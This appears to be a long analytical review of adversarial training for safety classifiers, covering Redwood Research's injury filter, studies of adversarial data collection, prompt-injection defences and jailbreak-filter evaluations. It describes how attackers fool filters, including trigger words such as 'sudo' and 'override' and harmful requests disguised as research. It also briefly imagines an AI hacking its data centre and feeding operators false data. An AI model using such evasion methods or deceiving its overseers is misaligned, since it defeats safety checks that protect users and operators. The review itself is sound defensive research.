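The severity ratings in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* are some evidence that adversarial training made the remaining failures less severe. On a scale from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the greatest severity), the rewrites that fooled later classifiers had somewhat lower average ratings. The one rater worked blind, so a wish to see improvement can't easily explain the trend. The trend also fits the longer attack times, since contractors have to weaken the injury further to get text past a classifier that is harder to fool.

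However, the ratings cover only what contractors submitted, and contractors had good reason to submit examples that only just met the definition. The ratings show how much milder those examples had to become, but not how severe the worst remaining failure is. The researchers acknowledge in their discussion that they could build more severe examples than the contractors did with the same tool, partly because they searched differently.

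Ten texts per classifier are also too few to rule out severe failures. If a share $p$ of successful attacks were severe, a sample of ten would contain none with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. This probability is 5% when $p$ is about 26%. So even if all ten texts sampled for the final classifier were mild, as many as a quarter of the successful attacks on it could have been severe.

The averages are uncertain for the same reason. If the ratings for each classifier had a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two averages of ten ratings each would have a margin of error of nearly two points. The rating also combined the severity of the injury with the likelihood that an injury had happened, so a vague hint of a death and a clear description of a cut could get the same number. A lower average may mean that the later texts were vaguer, even if the injuries in them were just as bad.

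The researchers also compared the worst of the ten texts for the baseline with the worst for the final classifier. In the baseline's worst text, someone insists that he is fine, and his companion tells him to look at his hand because "It's your only one!" In the final classifier's worst text, a woman who has jumped off a cliff meets her mother in the afterlife and then sees her father there, which implies that he has died too. The researchers treat the first text as an explicit mention of a lost hand and the second as indirect.

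This comparison is weaker evidence than the averages. If the two classifiers were equally good, the baseline would still have the worse example about half the time. Even the baseline's example only implies that someone lost a hand. If that was the worst of the baseline's ten examples, none of them plainly described a killing, so the sample can't show that adversarial training eliminated such failures.

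### Failures that need competence

Redwood Research also concluded that it had chosen the wrong kind of task. Its classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a scene, as even a well-intentioned system might. The catastrophes that worry Redwood require skill, such as an AI system hacking into the data centre it runs in and feeding the operators false data so that everything looks fine. A system skilled enough to do this would also be able to avoid doing it, so Redwood expects such catastrophes to be easy to avoid, given the right incentives.

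Ziegler gave Filan another reason to concentrate on severe failures. He said most AI failures at the time happened because the systems were "too dumb", and he expected these to become less common as AI improved. Failures in which a capable system pursues the wrong objective would not necessarily go away, he said, and would become more dangerous.

To study something closer to this, Redwood suggests counting only injuries that the new sentence describes vividly, and making the final system a fine-tuned generator instead of a filter. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, because it couldn't write a vivid injury except by luck. A generator that did fail would have to have learned something about how people describe injuries, and it should be able to use that to avoid them. Redwood leaves open whether this would work so neatly. Ziegler wanted to go further. He thought even a narrow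 definition of injury would fall short, because a system can still write about an injury without doing so deliberately.

The first change, a narrower definition, would not have prevented the failure with the exploding eyes. The death is vivid and appears in the new sentence, so it would still count under that definition, and the classifier would still have missed it. Narrowing the definition removes arguable cases, such as a remark about someone's "past life". This would make the test cleaner, but the classifier could still miss an obvious injury.

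There is a better case for switching to a generator. Early in the project, the team tested whether a language model had recognized an injury by having it continue the story. In one snippet, the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the next sentence says only that this had the expected effect. The classifier accepted the snippet, but the generator continued the story as though someone had been hurt. In this case, the generator had the information it needed to avoid writing that sentence.

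A generator can imply an injury without any sign that it has recognized one. In another snippet, priests aim deadly spells at a character named Fil, and the next sentence mentions that a few of them were successful. The fine-tuned generator and a smaller version of GPT-3 continued the story as if nothing bad had happened to Fil, while the largest GPT-3 recognized the harm. The generator in the experiment described injuries because the stories it had learned from were full of them, which required no plan to hurt anyone.

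The distinction is useful for deciding what to study, but a harmful text does the same damage whether or not the filter misunderstood it. The two kinds of failure can also occur together. In Ziegler's scenario of a generator that works against its filter, the generator needs skill, and it succeeds because the filter fails to understand something.

The team noticed part of this problem early on. It considered ignoring injuries that the generator didn't understand either, but noted that a classifier should perhaps be cautious about anything it doesn't understand. A more cautious classifier might have rejected the passage about the exploding eyes because it was so odd, but Redwood's classifier gave the passage a lower score than many ordinary harmless sentences.

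### Did the model lack the ability to see it?

If the classifier missed the death because it could not recognise it, a more capable model should catch it. Quintin Pope, the reader who tried the passage on GPT-3, got the right answer only when he had the model go through the text step by step. Redwood was unimpressed because the passage targeted a different model. Pope replied on the Redwood Research post that this missed the interesting result, that GPT-3 could fail without the step-by-step reading and succeed with it. He suspected that the pleasant opening had distracted GPT-3 too.

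If he is right, Redwood's two categories omit cases like GPT-3's, where the model could recognise the death but did not use that ability in a direct answer. The injury classifier also answers directly, with no written reasoning, so its miss does not prove that the underlying language model, DeBERTa, lacked the knowledge. But DeBERTa is much smaller than GPT-3, so it may have lacked it.

The evidence is thin. Pope tested only one severe passage and adjusted the instruction on it. The more usual instruction to think step by step often led to confused reasoning, and in the example he printed, GPT-3 concluded that the text contained no violence. He didn't report how often his method raised false alarms on harmless texts. Nobody had attacked the step-by-step version, and Pope said it would be interesting to see how hard that was.

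A filter built this way would also have trouble with conservative thresholds, because GPT-3 ends its reasoning with yes or no instead of a score. Pope suggested running it $n$ times and rejecting the text if at least $k$ runs found violence, which gives a threshold of about $k/n$. Even with $k=1$, matching the injury classifier's threshold of 0.002 would take 500 runs for every sentence. Another reader, Sam Marks, proposed training a classification head on the story together with the model's written reasoning. That would restore a continuous score and would also let an attacker trace which words affect the score, as Redwood's tool did.

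### Stronger attacks and more severe ones

After the project, Redwood Research moved to simpler tasks that a computer can check. It hoped to learn, among other things, whether training has to include the worst failures and how far training on weak attacks protects against stronger ones. Its explanation for the surviving failures depends on the answers, because if training on weak attacks were enough, the borderline examples should have protected the classifier.

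The scaling study by Howe and colleagues is only partly relevant here. Its models resisted a stronger version of the attack they had trained on, but the stronger attack just searched longer for a string to add to the text. The text itself stayed the same, so the spam was no worse than in a weaker attack. Redwood's contractors, by contrast, differed from its researcher in what they were looking for as well as in how hard they looked.

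To test the two explanations, developers could collect adversarial examples, have several people rate their severity, and train one copy of the classifier on borderline examples and another on the same number of severe ones. Attackers who didn't know which copy they were facing would then search both for severe failures, with the same tool and the same amount of time. If severe failures were much harder to find in the second copy, Redwood would be right about the contractors' instructions. If both copies failed equally often, better instructions alone would probably not have made the project succeed.

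## Does the training protect against anything but the attacks it used?

Texts written to fool a classifier often share features unrelated to harm, and a classifier can learn to react to those features instead. Redwood Research's rewriting tool took its replacement words from another language model, and many contractors reused the same few tactics. Redwood suspects that its classifier learned to recognise signs of these methods, and that much of the measured gain against attacks came from extra caution towards texts that contained them.

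The make-up of the training data encouraged such caution. Labellers judged 62% of the training rewrites injurious, but only 10% of the ordinary training snippets. The odds that a recognisable rewrite is injurious are therefore about 1.6 to 1, roughly 15 times the 1 to 9 odds for an ordinary snippet. A classifier that learned nothing from the rewrites except how to spot them would still lower its training loss by multiplying its estimated odds of injury by 15 whenever it spotted one. Contractors would then have to lower the odds by a further factor of 15 to get a text past the threshold, which would take longer even though the classifier was no better at recognising injuries.

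### A cue that catches only attacks

Suppose a filter for violent threats rejects any message whose log-odds of harm are above −6, which is a score of about 0.0025. Attackers use software that suggests replacement words, and it tends to suggest rare synonyms, such as "conveyance" for "car". The filter calculates the log-odds as

$$z(x) = z_0(x) + w\,c(x)$$

where $z_0(x)$ depends on what the message says, $c(x)$ is 1 if the message contains a rare synonym and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the weight of that cue. Before adversarial training, $w$ is zero.

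The developers store 1,000 successful attacks, all of which contain a rare synonym. Their values of $z_0$ are spread evenly between −10 and −6. Training raises $w$ to 3 and changes nothing else, so the filter now catches every stored attack with $z_0$ above −9.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 stored attacks | 1,000 missed | 250 missed |
| The same attacks with common words put back | 1,000 missed | 1,000 missed |
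| 10,000 ordinary threats, none with a rare synonym | 20 missed | 20 missed |
| 100,000 harmless messages, 50 with a rare synonym | Some false alarms | At most 50 more |

The second row assumes that putting the common word back leaves $z_0$ unchanged. Attackers who keep using the software now need more time, because they have to lower $z_0$ by another three units. The filter has learned nothing about threats here, unlike in the earlier example with antique weapons, where it learned about a real kind of threat. The false alarm rate barely moves because ordinary messages rarely contain the cue.

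To test for such a cue, developers can remove it from an attack that the filter catches and see whether the attack gets through, or add it to a harmless message and see whether the filter rejects it.

### Was Redwood's classifier only recognising the tool?

Attack times without the tool are evidence against the simplest version of Redwood's suspicion. Contractors who wrote attacks unaided also needed about twice as long to fool the final classifier as to fool the baseline. Their texts contained no words suggested by the tool, so recognition of the tool's output can't explain that gain. It also can't explain why the two intermediate classifiers, which were trained without any tool-assisted rewrites, took longer to break than the baseline.

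But the final classifier had trained on manual attacks and on GPT-3's paraphrases of them, so unaided attacks were not new to it either. People hired for the same job may also reuse the same plots and ways of hinting at an injury, with or without software. The classifier could have learned to recognise the contractors' habits instead of the tool's vocabulary, and the timing experiment can't rule this out.

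The classifier is unlikely to have fully recognized the rewrites, though, because most would then have scored above 0.5, and almost none did. Slightly higher scores would be enough to explain why attacks took longer at the much lower conservative threshold.

Redwood may already have the data for a better test. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* reports that labellers judged 84% of the 1,584 test rewrites injurious, which leaves about 250 judged harmless. Some of these harmless rewrites got past the baseline, as did the injurious rewrites aimed at it. If the final classifier rejects these two groups about equally often, it is probably reacting to how they were written, but if it rejects mainly the injurious ones, it has learned something about injuries.

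### A randomised comparison

Redwood's experiment compared classifiers trained with and without attacks, but it didn't compare attack data with the same amount of new, ordinary human-written data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, on a different task in which models read a short passage and a question, then picked out the words in the passage that answered it.

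The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to write questions that the language model BERT would get wrong, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three saw the same passages, the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, and wrote five questions for each. Workers earned a base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Those in the two adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for every question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. 741 people wrote questions, and other workers checked about a fifth of the results. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

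To compare the data fairly, the researchers kept only passages for which at least one question had fooled the model. If three of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, they built three datasets from it:

- the three questions that fooled BERT;
- three questions drawn at random from all five attempts to fool BERT, whether or not they had worked;
- three questions drawn at random from those written with no model involved.

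Each BERT dataset therefore had about 11,300 training questions on the same passages. The researchers did the same with ELECTRA, which gave about 14,600 questions per dataset. They fine-tuned BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa on every dataset and ran each experiment ten times.

The table gives RoBERTa's average exact-match score after training on the BERT datasets. The exact-match score is the percentage of answers that match the reference answer word for word. Earlier researchers built the three adversarial test sets by having people fool other models. The other twelve test sets come from a public collection of question-answering tests.

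| Test set | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on all attempts | Trained on successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, against RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial, against BERT | 20.0 | 31.3 | 30.2 |
| Adversarial, against BiDAF (an older model) | 40.0 | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| RACE | 29.5 | 31.6 | 28.2 |
| HotpotQA | 52.0 | 50.7 | 46.5 |
| Relation Extraction | 72.6 | 71.0 | 67.0 |
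| BioASQ | 41.3 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| Natural Questions | 47.9 | 48.1 | 41.6 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 65.4 | 60.0 |
| SearchQA | 24.9 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| DuoRC | 41.1 | 36.7 | 31.4 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 39.5 | 33.8 |
| TextbookQA | 35.6 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
| Average of the last twelve | 43.9 | 42.6 | 38.0 |

Training on successful attacks raised scores on the adversarial sets by 6 to 10 points more than training on ordinary questions did. (The paper's text gives the largest gain as 9.3 points, but its table implies 10.2.) The same training lowered scores on eleven of the other twelve sets, by about seven points on average. The exception was DROP, whose creators also had people write questions to fool a model.

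The benefit was less consistent for the other two models. On two of the adversarial sets, BERT gained at most two points from training on successful attacks, and on the third it lost five. Training ELECTRA on questions written to fool it improved its results on adversarial sets no more than training it on ordinary questions did. The harm was clearer, since training BERT on ordinary questions instead gave significantly better results on nine of the twelve other sets, by more than ten points on six of them.

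Redwood mixed its attacks with a much larger amount of ordinary data, so its setup was closer to the experiment in which Kaushik and colleagues added their new questions to an existing set of 23,100. Adding successful attacks raised RoBERTa's scores on the adversarial sets by 9 to 12 points compared with training on the existing questions alone. Its score on ordinary validation questions from the existing set went from 73.5 to 72.6. Adding the same number of ordinary questions instead gave 73.0. As in Redwood's experiment, resistance to attack improved and performance on ordinary data stayed about the same. The ordinary score left plenty of room for improvement, so a floor effect can't explain why it didn't rise.

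The size of these effects may not carry over to classifiers. A question-answering model has no rejection threshold or false negative rate, so a ten-point drop in exact match has no direct equivalent in a filter that misses one injury in a thousand. But the random assignment makes it hard to attribute the result to better workers, easier passages or a larger dataset. Trying to fool a model changed the data, and models trained on that data did better on similar tests and usually worse on different ones. A classifier trained on attacks could have the same problem, since it also learns from whatever its attackers chose to write.

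### Why training on attacks can hurt

Workers who earn a bonus for fooling a model soon notice which questions it answers well and write fewer of them. In the validation data for BERT, 148 of the 1,130 ordinary questions began with "when", but only 50 of the successful attacks did. The attacks also included fewer "who" questions (159, compared with 220) and more "what" questions (587, compared with 416). If the training data had the same mix, it contained about 500 "when" questions for a model trained on attacks and about 1,500 for a model trained on ordinary questions. In small samples, questions that required reasoning about numbers were also more common in the attack data, which may help explain the gain on DROP.

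Keeping only the successes distorts the mix further. If workers write a share $p_k$ of their questions about type $k$, and the model gets a share $e_k$ of those wrong, then the share of type $k$ among the successful attacks is

$$q_k = \frac{p_k\, e_k}{\sum_j p_j\, e_j}$$

Suppose half the questions are about dates and half about quantities, and the model gets 10% of the date questions and 40% of the quantity questions wrong. Only a fifth of the successful attacks will then be about dates. This mix reflects one model's weaknesses, and a different model trained on these attacks may need more date questions.

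Labelling mistakes also accumulate in this way, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail whenever the reference answer is wrong. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong and the model fails on 25% of the remaining questions, about 11% of the apparently successful attacks are labelling mistakes. Checks by other workers remove some of these mistakes, but a collection of successful attacks will usually have a higher share of wrong labels than the questions it came from.

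Both problems could help explain why the random sample of all attempts did better than the successes alone. For RoBERTa, training on the random sample brought nearly the same gains on adversarial sets as training on the successes, and the average score on the other twelve sets was only 1.3 points lower than with ordinary questions. Developers who discard every failed attack may therefore be losing useful training data.

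The effect on Redwood's mix was probably smaller, because attacks made up 11% of the final classifier's training data, compared with a third of the combined question-answering data. The rest of Redwood's snippets came from ordinary stories. Kaushik and colleagues also suggest giving workers an existing question to edit, so that they don't choose the topic. Redwood's tool-assisted rewrites already worked like this, since each one started from an existing violent passage, but the contractors could still change any word.

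### Cues in defences against prompt injection

The randomised study shows that training on attacks can fail to generalise, but it doesn't identify a cue. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for cues by adding them to harmless text. They tested language models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, an attack that inserts hostile instructions into the text a model is working on. Developers train these defences on harmless prompts and known attacks collected in advance, which is simpler than repeatedly attacking the current model.

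Hostile instructions often come late in a prompt, so the researchers put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and compared how often the model refused each. With a defence called StruQ, Llama 3 refused 6% of the general-knowledge questions placed first and 90% of those placed second, compared with 0.5% and 4% without the defence. Another model, Mistral, went from 1% to 90% with a different defence. The classifiers in the scaling study had a related weakness, since they resisted attack strings best in the position where they had seen them in training.

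Li and colleagues also inserted words that are common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", into harmless prompts. Inserting one of these words raised false refusals by up to 50%. A technical term of similar length, inserted as a control, had no such effect. This is the check described above for the rare synonyms, and here the models did react to the cue.

A cue can also identify the dataset a text comes from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts. He trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. On new prompts from datasets used in training, a probe's AUC was 0.996, meaning that a randomly chosen malicious prompt had a 99.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. When he left out each dataset in turn, training on the other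 17 and testing on the one left out, the AUC fell to 0.912.

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe that recognises the dataset knows the answer. Recognising it is easy: a separate classifier named the right dataset 96.6% of the time. To find out which features depended on this, Fomin compared the weight $w_j$ of each feature in the full probe with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset $i$ was missing from training:

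$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If $r_j$ is near 1, the feature is useful whichever dataset is missing. If it is near zero or negative, the feature's weight comes from a single dataset. For instance, a feature that detects email formatting might count as a sign of harmlessness only because one harmless dataset consists of emails. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts of this kind, depending on the model.

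The datasets with only one kind of prompt don't explain the whole gap, because accuracy also dropped on mixed ones. These probes weren't adversarially trained. Fomin also works for a company that sells security for AI agents. Still, his results show how a held-out test can look nearly perfect if its examples come from the same sources as the training data. Redwood's held-out rewrites have this limitation, because they came from the same tool and contractors as its training rewrites.

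### Familiar and new prompts

Several recent evaluations compare how finished safety classifiers perform on published prompts and on new ones. Not all of these classifiers had adversarial training, so a low score on new prompts is weak evidence about that method in particular. A high score on published prompts may also reflect contamination, meaning that the developers trained on the test prompts, perhaps unknowingly.

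*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public classifiers on 1,300 published prompts and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the published prompts, with 91.0% correct, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. However, about 500 of the published prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, so a classifier that lets nearly everything through would also show a large drop.

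The last two columns below are estimates that correct for this using Young's overall figures for harmful and harmless prompts. They assume that each classifier did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

| Classifier | Correct, published prompts | Correct, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, published | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
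| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

For LlamaGuard-3-8B, most of the 26-point drop disappears, because the classifier caught few harmful prompts of either sort. A large gap remains for the three classifiers that did best on published prompts. Part of that gap may exist because many of the new prompts present a harmful request as ordinary business or research, which would be hard to judge even for a classifier that had memorised nothing. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may favour attack styles that were expected to succeed, and that the results can't prove contamination.

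*GuardNet* (2026) reports the most extreme drop. A detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, but scored 0.000 on 200 prompts from the JBB-Behaviors collection because it flagged none of the harmful ones. *GuardNet* interprets this as memorisation. A mismatch between the detector and the test is at least as plausible, because Fomin describes the detector as designed for prompt injection, while the harmful prompts in this collection are mostly plain requests for harmful content. Classifiers built to recognise harmful requests made relatively few errors on the published prompts in Young's study, which include the same collection.

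## Does retraining more often help?

Attackers have little reason to look for a new tactic while an old one still works. Redwood Research updated its injury classifier only once while contractors were using the final version of the rewriting tool, and many contractors found a simple tactic and repeated it. Redwood thinks that retraining after each of many small batches of attacks might have blocked these tactics quickly and forced contractors to cover more kinds of text.

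In static collection, people gather adversarial examples against one fixed model. In dynamic collection, developers retrain the model after each round, and attackers then face the new version. Suppose a filter for violent threats has five weaknesses. At any time, 80% of attacks use the easiest trick that still works, 80% of the rest use the next easiest, and so on. The developers need about 150 examples of a trick to fix the weakness behind it. If they collect 1,000 attacks against a fixed filter, 800 use the easiest trick and 160 use the next, which leaves only 40 for the other three, so training fixes two weaknesses. If they instead collect the 1,000 attacks in five batches of 200 and retrain after each, every batch contains at least 160 attacks on the easiest remaining weakness, so training fixes all five.

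Retraining more often helps only if the classifier learns each trick before the next round. Redwood's classifier still rated nearly all new rewrites as harmless at a threshold of 0.5, so more frequent updates might not have stopped the contractors' tactics from working. The failure rate on randomly sampled texts also falls only if the same weaknesses cause failures in ordinary texts. Redwood hoped that more rounds would help with this too. Once the classifier rejected every text it could recognise as an attack, contractors would have to write texts that looked like ordinary stories, and training on those might reduce failures everywhere. Redwood offered this as speculation and did not test it on the injury classifier.

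Stored attacks also go out of date, because training changes which inputs fool the model. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) shows this with logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. One version trained on ordinary data plus ten attacked copies of it, all generated against a fixed model. The other trained on attacks generated against its own current weights. Against the finished models, small attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time for the first version and 0.8% for the second. Larger attacks succeeded 32.2% and 1.6% of the time. However, a computer generated new attacks throughout training, which human writers can't do.

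### Three rounds of offensive messages

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, tried repeated retraining with human attackers. They started with a BERT classifier trained to spot offensive comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers earned a point for writing a message that they considered offensive but the classifier accepted, with two tries for each point and up to five points per session. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier and repeated the process, for three rounds in total. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier.

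Retraining did block attacks that had worked before. The average score fell from 4.6 points in the first round to 2.6 in the second and 1.6 in the third. In the third round, 65% of the submitted messages would have fooled the original classifier but not the retrained one, and only 18% fooled both. Profanity also became rarer, appearing in about 18% of messages written without a classifier, 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. The share of messages containing the word "not" rose from 5.8% to 9.8% over the same rounds.

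The researchers trained the final classifiers on the Wikipedia comments plus one set of 3,000 messages, some of which they held out for validation and testing. The ordinary test set contained 300 offensive messages written without a classifier and 2,700 safe ones. The attack test set contained 100 offensive messages from each adversarial round. The counts below follow from the precision and recall the researchers report.

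| Classifier | Ordinary offensive messages missed (of 300) | False alarms (of 2,700) | Attacks missed (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 126 | 37 | 300, by design |
| With standard messages | 44 | 26 | 214 |
| With three adversarial rounds | 25 | 82 | 105 |

The adversarially trained classifier missed half as many attacks as the one trained on standard messages. The comparison was fair to the standard classifier, because workers had chosen the attacks to fool earlier adversarially trained versions instead.

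It also missed fewer ordinary offensive messages, but it raised three times as many false alarms. On the Wikipedia comments, it missed 14% of offensive comments instead of 18%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 82% to 71%. Lowering the threshold would have a similar effect. After training, the researchers adjusted each classifier's final bias, which works like moving the threshold, to get the best F1 score on its own kind of data. This left the two classifiers with different false alarm rates, so the lower miss rate is weak evidence that adversarial training made one of them better at recognising ordinary offensive messages.

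On the ordinary test, training on standard data gave higher scores on F1, which counts both kinds of error. The score rose from 83.3 to 85.8 and then 88.0 with each additional 1,000 standard messages, while with adversarial rounds it rose from 83.0 to 85.3 and then fell to 83.7. Dinan and colleagues suspect that the third round made the classifier too specialised in attacks.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of retraining, because nobody collected 3,000 attacks against the original classifier alone. The three rounds of retraining also covered only single messages, and they gave the classifier little protection against offence that depends on context. When workers attacked the final classifier with replies in a conversation, their average score went back up to 2.9. For example, a reply that encourages someone to go ahead is harmless on its own but cruel if the person has just asked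 whether to hurt themselves.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams et al., 2021) included the missing comparison and ran it for much longer. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it. The researchers used only ten passages (paragraphs from old books) so that a model could improve noticeably from one round to the next.

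Three separate groups of about 100 to 120 crowdworkers wrote statements about these passages:

- The first group wrote them without a model.
- The second tried to fool a model that never changed.
- The third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round on all the data from that group so far.

Each group wrote 11,000 statements, 550 in each of 20 rounds. Workers facing a model saw its answer after every statement and earned a bonus when they fooled it. Other workers then labelled each statement without seeing the original label. The researchers kept statements on which all three labellers, or four out of five, agreed, which left 7,684 from the first group, 7,102 from the second and 6,911 from the third. They kept these statements whether or not they had fooled the model, which avoids some of the distortion that comes from training only on those that did.

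Three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote the test set without using a model. The researchers wrote 680 statements and the specialists wrote 320, all about the same ten passages. The researchers then removed 21 statements that too many crowdworkers had labelled incorrectly. Individual workers labelled 93.2% of the remaining statements correctly.

Standard data, written without a model, gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds. Accuracy then levelled off with standard data but kept improving with both kinds of adversarial data. After 20 rounds, the model trained on dynamic data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data (McNemar's test, p < 0.01). Its best accuracy was 84.4%, an error rate of roughly 16%, compared with 21% for standard data. Dynamic data also gave higher accuracy than static data, and static data gave higher accuracy than standard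 data, each at p < 0.05.

The statements themselves fit the proposed mechanism. People fooled the fixed model about equally often throughout, but the retrained model became harder to fool. Only the dynamic statements grew more grammatically complex from round to round. To measure repetition, the researchers scored each statement's similarity to its closest match in the same set, based on shared words and phrases. The average similarity was 41.2 for standard data, 41.9 for static data and 39.5 for dynamic data. People attacking a fixed model thus repeated themselves at least as much as people with no model to fool, and retraining reduced the repetition.

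Some of the benefit came from attacking a model, whether or not it was retrained. In the standard data, a model that saw only the statements, not the passages, could guess 75% of the labels, so many labels could be guessed from the statement alone. This fell to 69% for static data and 70% for dynamic data, so retraining did not make the labels any harder to guess this way.

The dynamic data also helped a model that nobody had attacked. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a newer language model, on each of the three sets, its accuracy was 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with static data and 85.8% with dynamic data. Static data, which was collected against a fixed model, was enough to produce more than half of the total gain. Dynamic examples cost about twice as much as standard ones, but the researchers judge them better value in the long run because standard data stops helping.

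The main limit of this experiment is that it used only ten passages. By the end, the model had seen about 700 statements on each, and the test used the same passages. On two public test sets that use other texts, all three final models did about as well as the model they had started from. Twenty rounds of retraining had made the model better at judging new statements about familiar passages, but not at the task in general. The errors were also common enough to measure easily, unlike the injury classifier's failures on ordinary stories.

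### Why one round can give a different answer

The randomised question-answering study by Kaushik and colleagues used a single round against fixed models and found that adversarial data usually hurt performance on other kinds of test. The 20-round study's results are partly consistent with this. Its early rounds also favoured standard data, and it too found no benefit on texts from other sources. Its large improvement was on independently written questions about the training passages, a kind of test that the question-answering study did not include.

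The one-round study had around 11,000 questions in each dataset, as many as either group of attackers wrote over 20 rounds, so the number of questions alone doesn't explain the difference in results. But the one-round study had at most five questions per passage, while the longer study had hundreds. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of varied and difficult examples is hard to learn from, and that a larger set eventually covers enough of the task to help. If this is right, a few attacks on each of many passages may keep a model in the early phase, even when the total is large.

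The result only weakly supports Redwood's idea. Redwood's 4,904 tool-assisted rewrites would have made about nine rounds of 550, more than the four rounds in which standard data did best. But the rewrites came from many different stories, and the filter had to work on stories it had never seen.

### Static and updated training for safety filters

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on filters for harmful chatbot requests. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter filter for 20 rounds, with 500 examples per round. In every round, a program attacked the current filter, using a set of strategies that grew during training. The researchers also trained versions with the same budget and number of examples but without some of these updates. The table gives the average share of harmful prompts missed on nine public test sets.

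| Training | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|
| None (the original filter) | 15.3% |
| One fixed set of attacks | 10.4% |
| New attacks each round, fixed repertoire of 100 strategies | 9.7% |
| New attacks each round, fixed repertoire of 200 strategies | 7.5% |
| Growing repertoire, not guided by the current filter | 8.3% |
| Growing repertoire, guided by the current filter | 5.0% |

The fixed set of attacks came from the final program, which had all 200 of its strategies, so comparing that set with the fourth row comes closest to isolating the effect of new attacks on the current filter. In that comparison, the new attacks cut misses by 28%. Letting the attacker adapt as well brought the total reduction to about half.

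The researchers also tested the filter on kinds of attack they had kept out of training. As the attacker's repertoire grew from 50 to 200 strategies, the share of these attacks that got past the filter fell from 54% to 26%. When the attacker was limited to the same 50 strategies throughout, 49% still got through at the end. Frequent retraining apparently does little to stop unfamiliar attacks if the attacker has no new strategies to try.

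These gains may partly reflect a stricter filter, which can't be ruled out because Qi and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate for each version in the table. The finished filter passed nearly all ordinary exam-style questions, but it rejected 20% of the harmless test prompts designed to resemble harmful ones. In another experiment, when they removed disguised harmless prompts from the training data, the filter caught more harmful prompts, but its rejections on the same harmless test rose from 20% to 41%. They also trained with a single random seed, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

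Other developers combine retraining with an archive of old attacks. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a filter that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action. Each round adds new attacks to the training data and keeps successful strategies for later rounds. The developers label each proposed action based on what happens when they run it in an isolated test environment, even if the filter would block it. They also include equal numbers of permitted and forbidden actions, so an example's presence in the attack data does not reveal its label.

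### What Anthropic's filters can show

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of filters that it revised over several versions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes training them mainly on synthetic data. A language model wrote harmful and harmless examples from a list of rules, and programs then translated, paraphrased or disguised these examples. Another language model wrote more attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The researchers had earlier tried training chatbots directly on successful attacks, but found the protection did not reliably carry over, for instance from ordinary text to computer code.

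Paid participants attacked an early version for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a single method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But that version refused about 44% of the requests in the company's ordinary traffic. With improved training methods, the company reduced this to about 1.74%. In a sample of the participants' stored attacks, fewer succeeded than before.

This large improvement may not come from the extra round of training alone, because the company also added more rules about harmless content, reset the thresholds, expanded the range of disguises in the training data and switched to a smaller base model. The attackers had never targeted the new version, so testing on the stored attacks favoured it.

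A separate test on chemical weapons had a clearer baseline. Without filters, 86% of attacks on the chatbot succeeded. With filters, fewer than 5% did, even though the attacks used techniques left out of the training data. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. This test measured the benefit of having filters, not of retraining them. In controlled comparisons at a fixed false alarm rate, more training data improved the filters, and a wider range of disguises generally did too. Developers may therefore be able to generate in advance some of the variety that dynamic collection provides.

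Cunningham and colleagues report on four later systems. Their failure rates come from paid attackers, and their refusal rates from ordinary traffic.

| System | High-risk failures per million attempts | Traffic refused | Changes from the previous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 18.7 | 0.073% | |
| One filter that reads both together | 8.9 | 0.038% | Filter design, protected chatbot |
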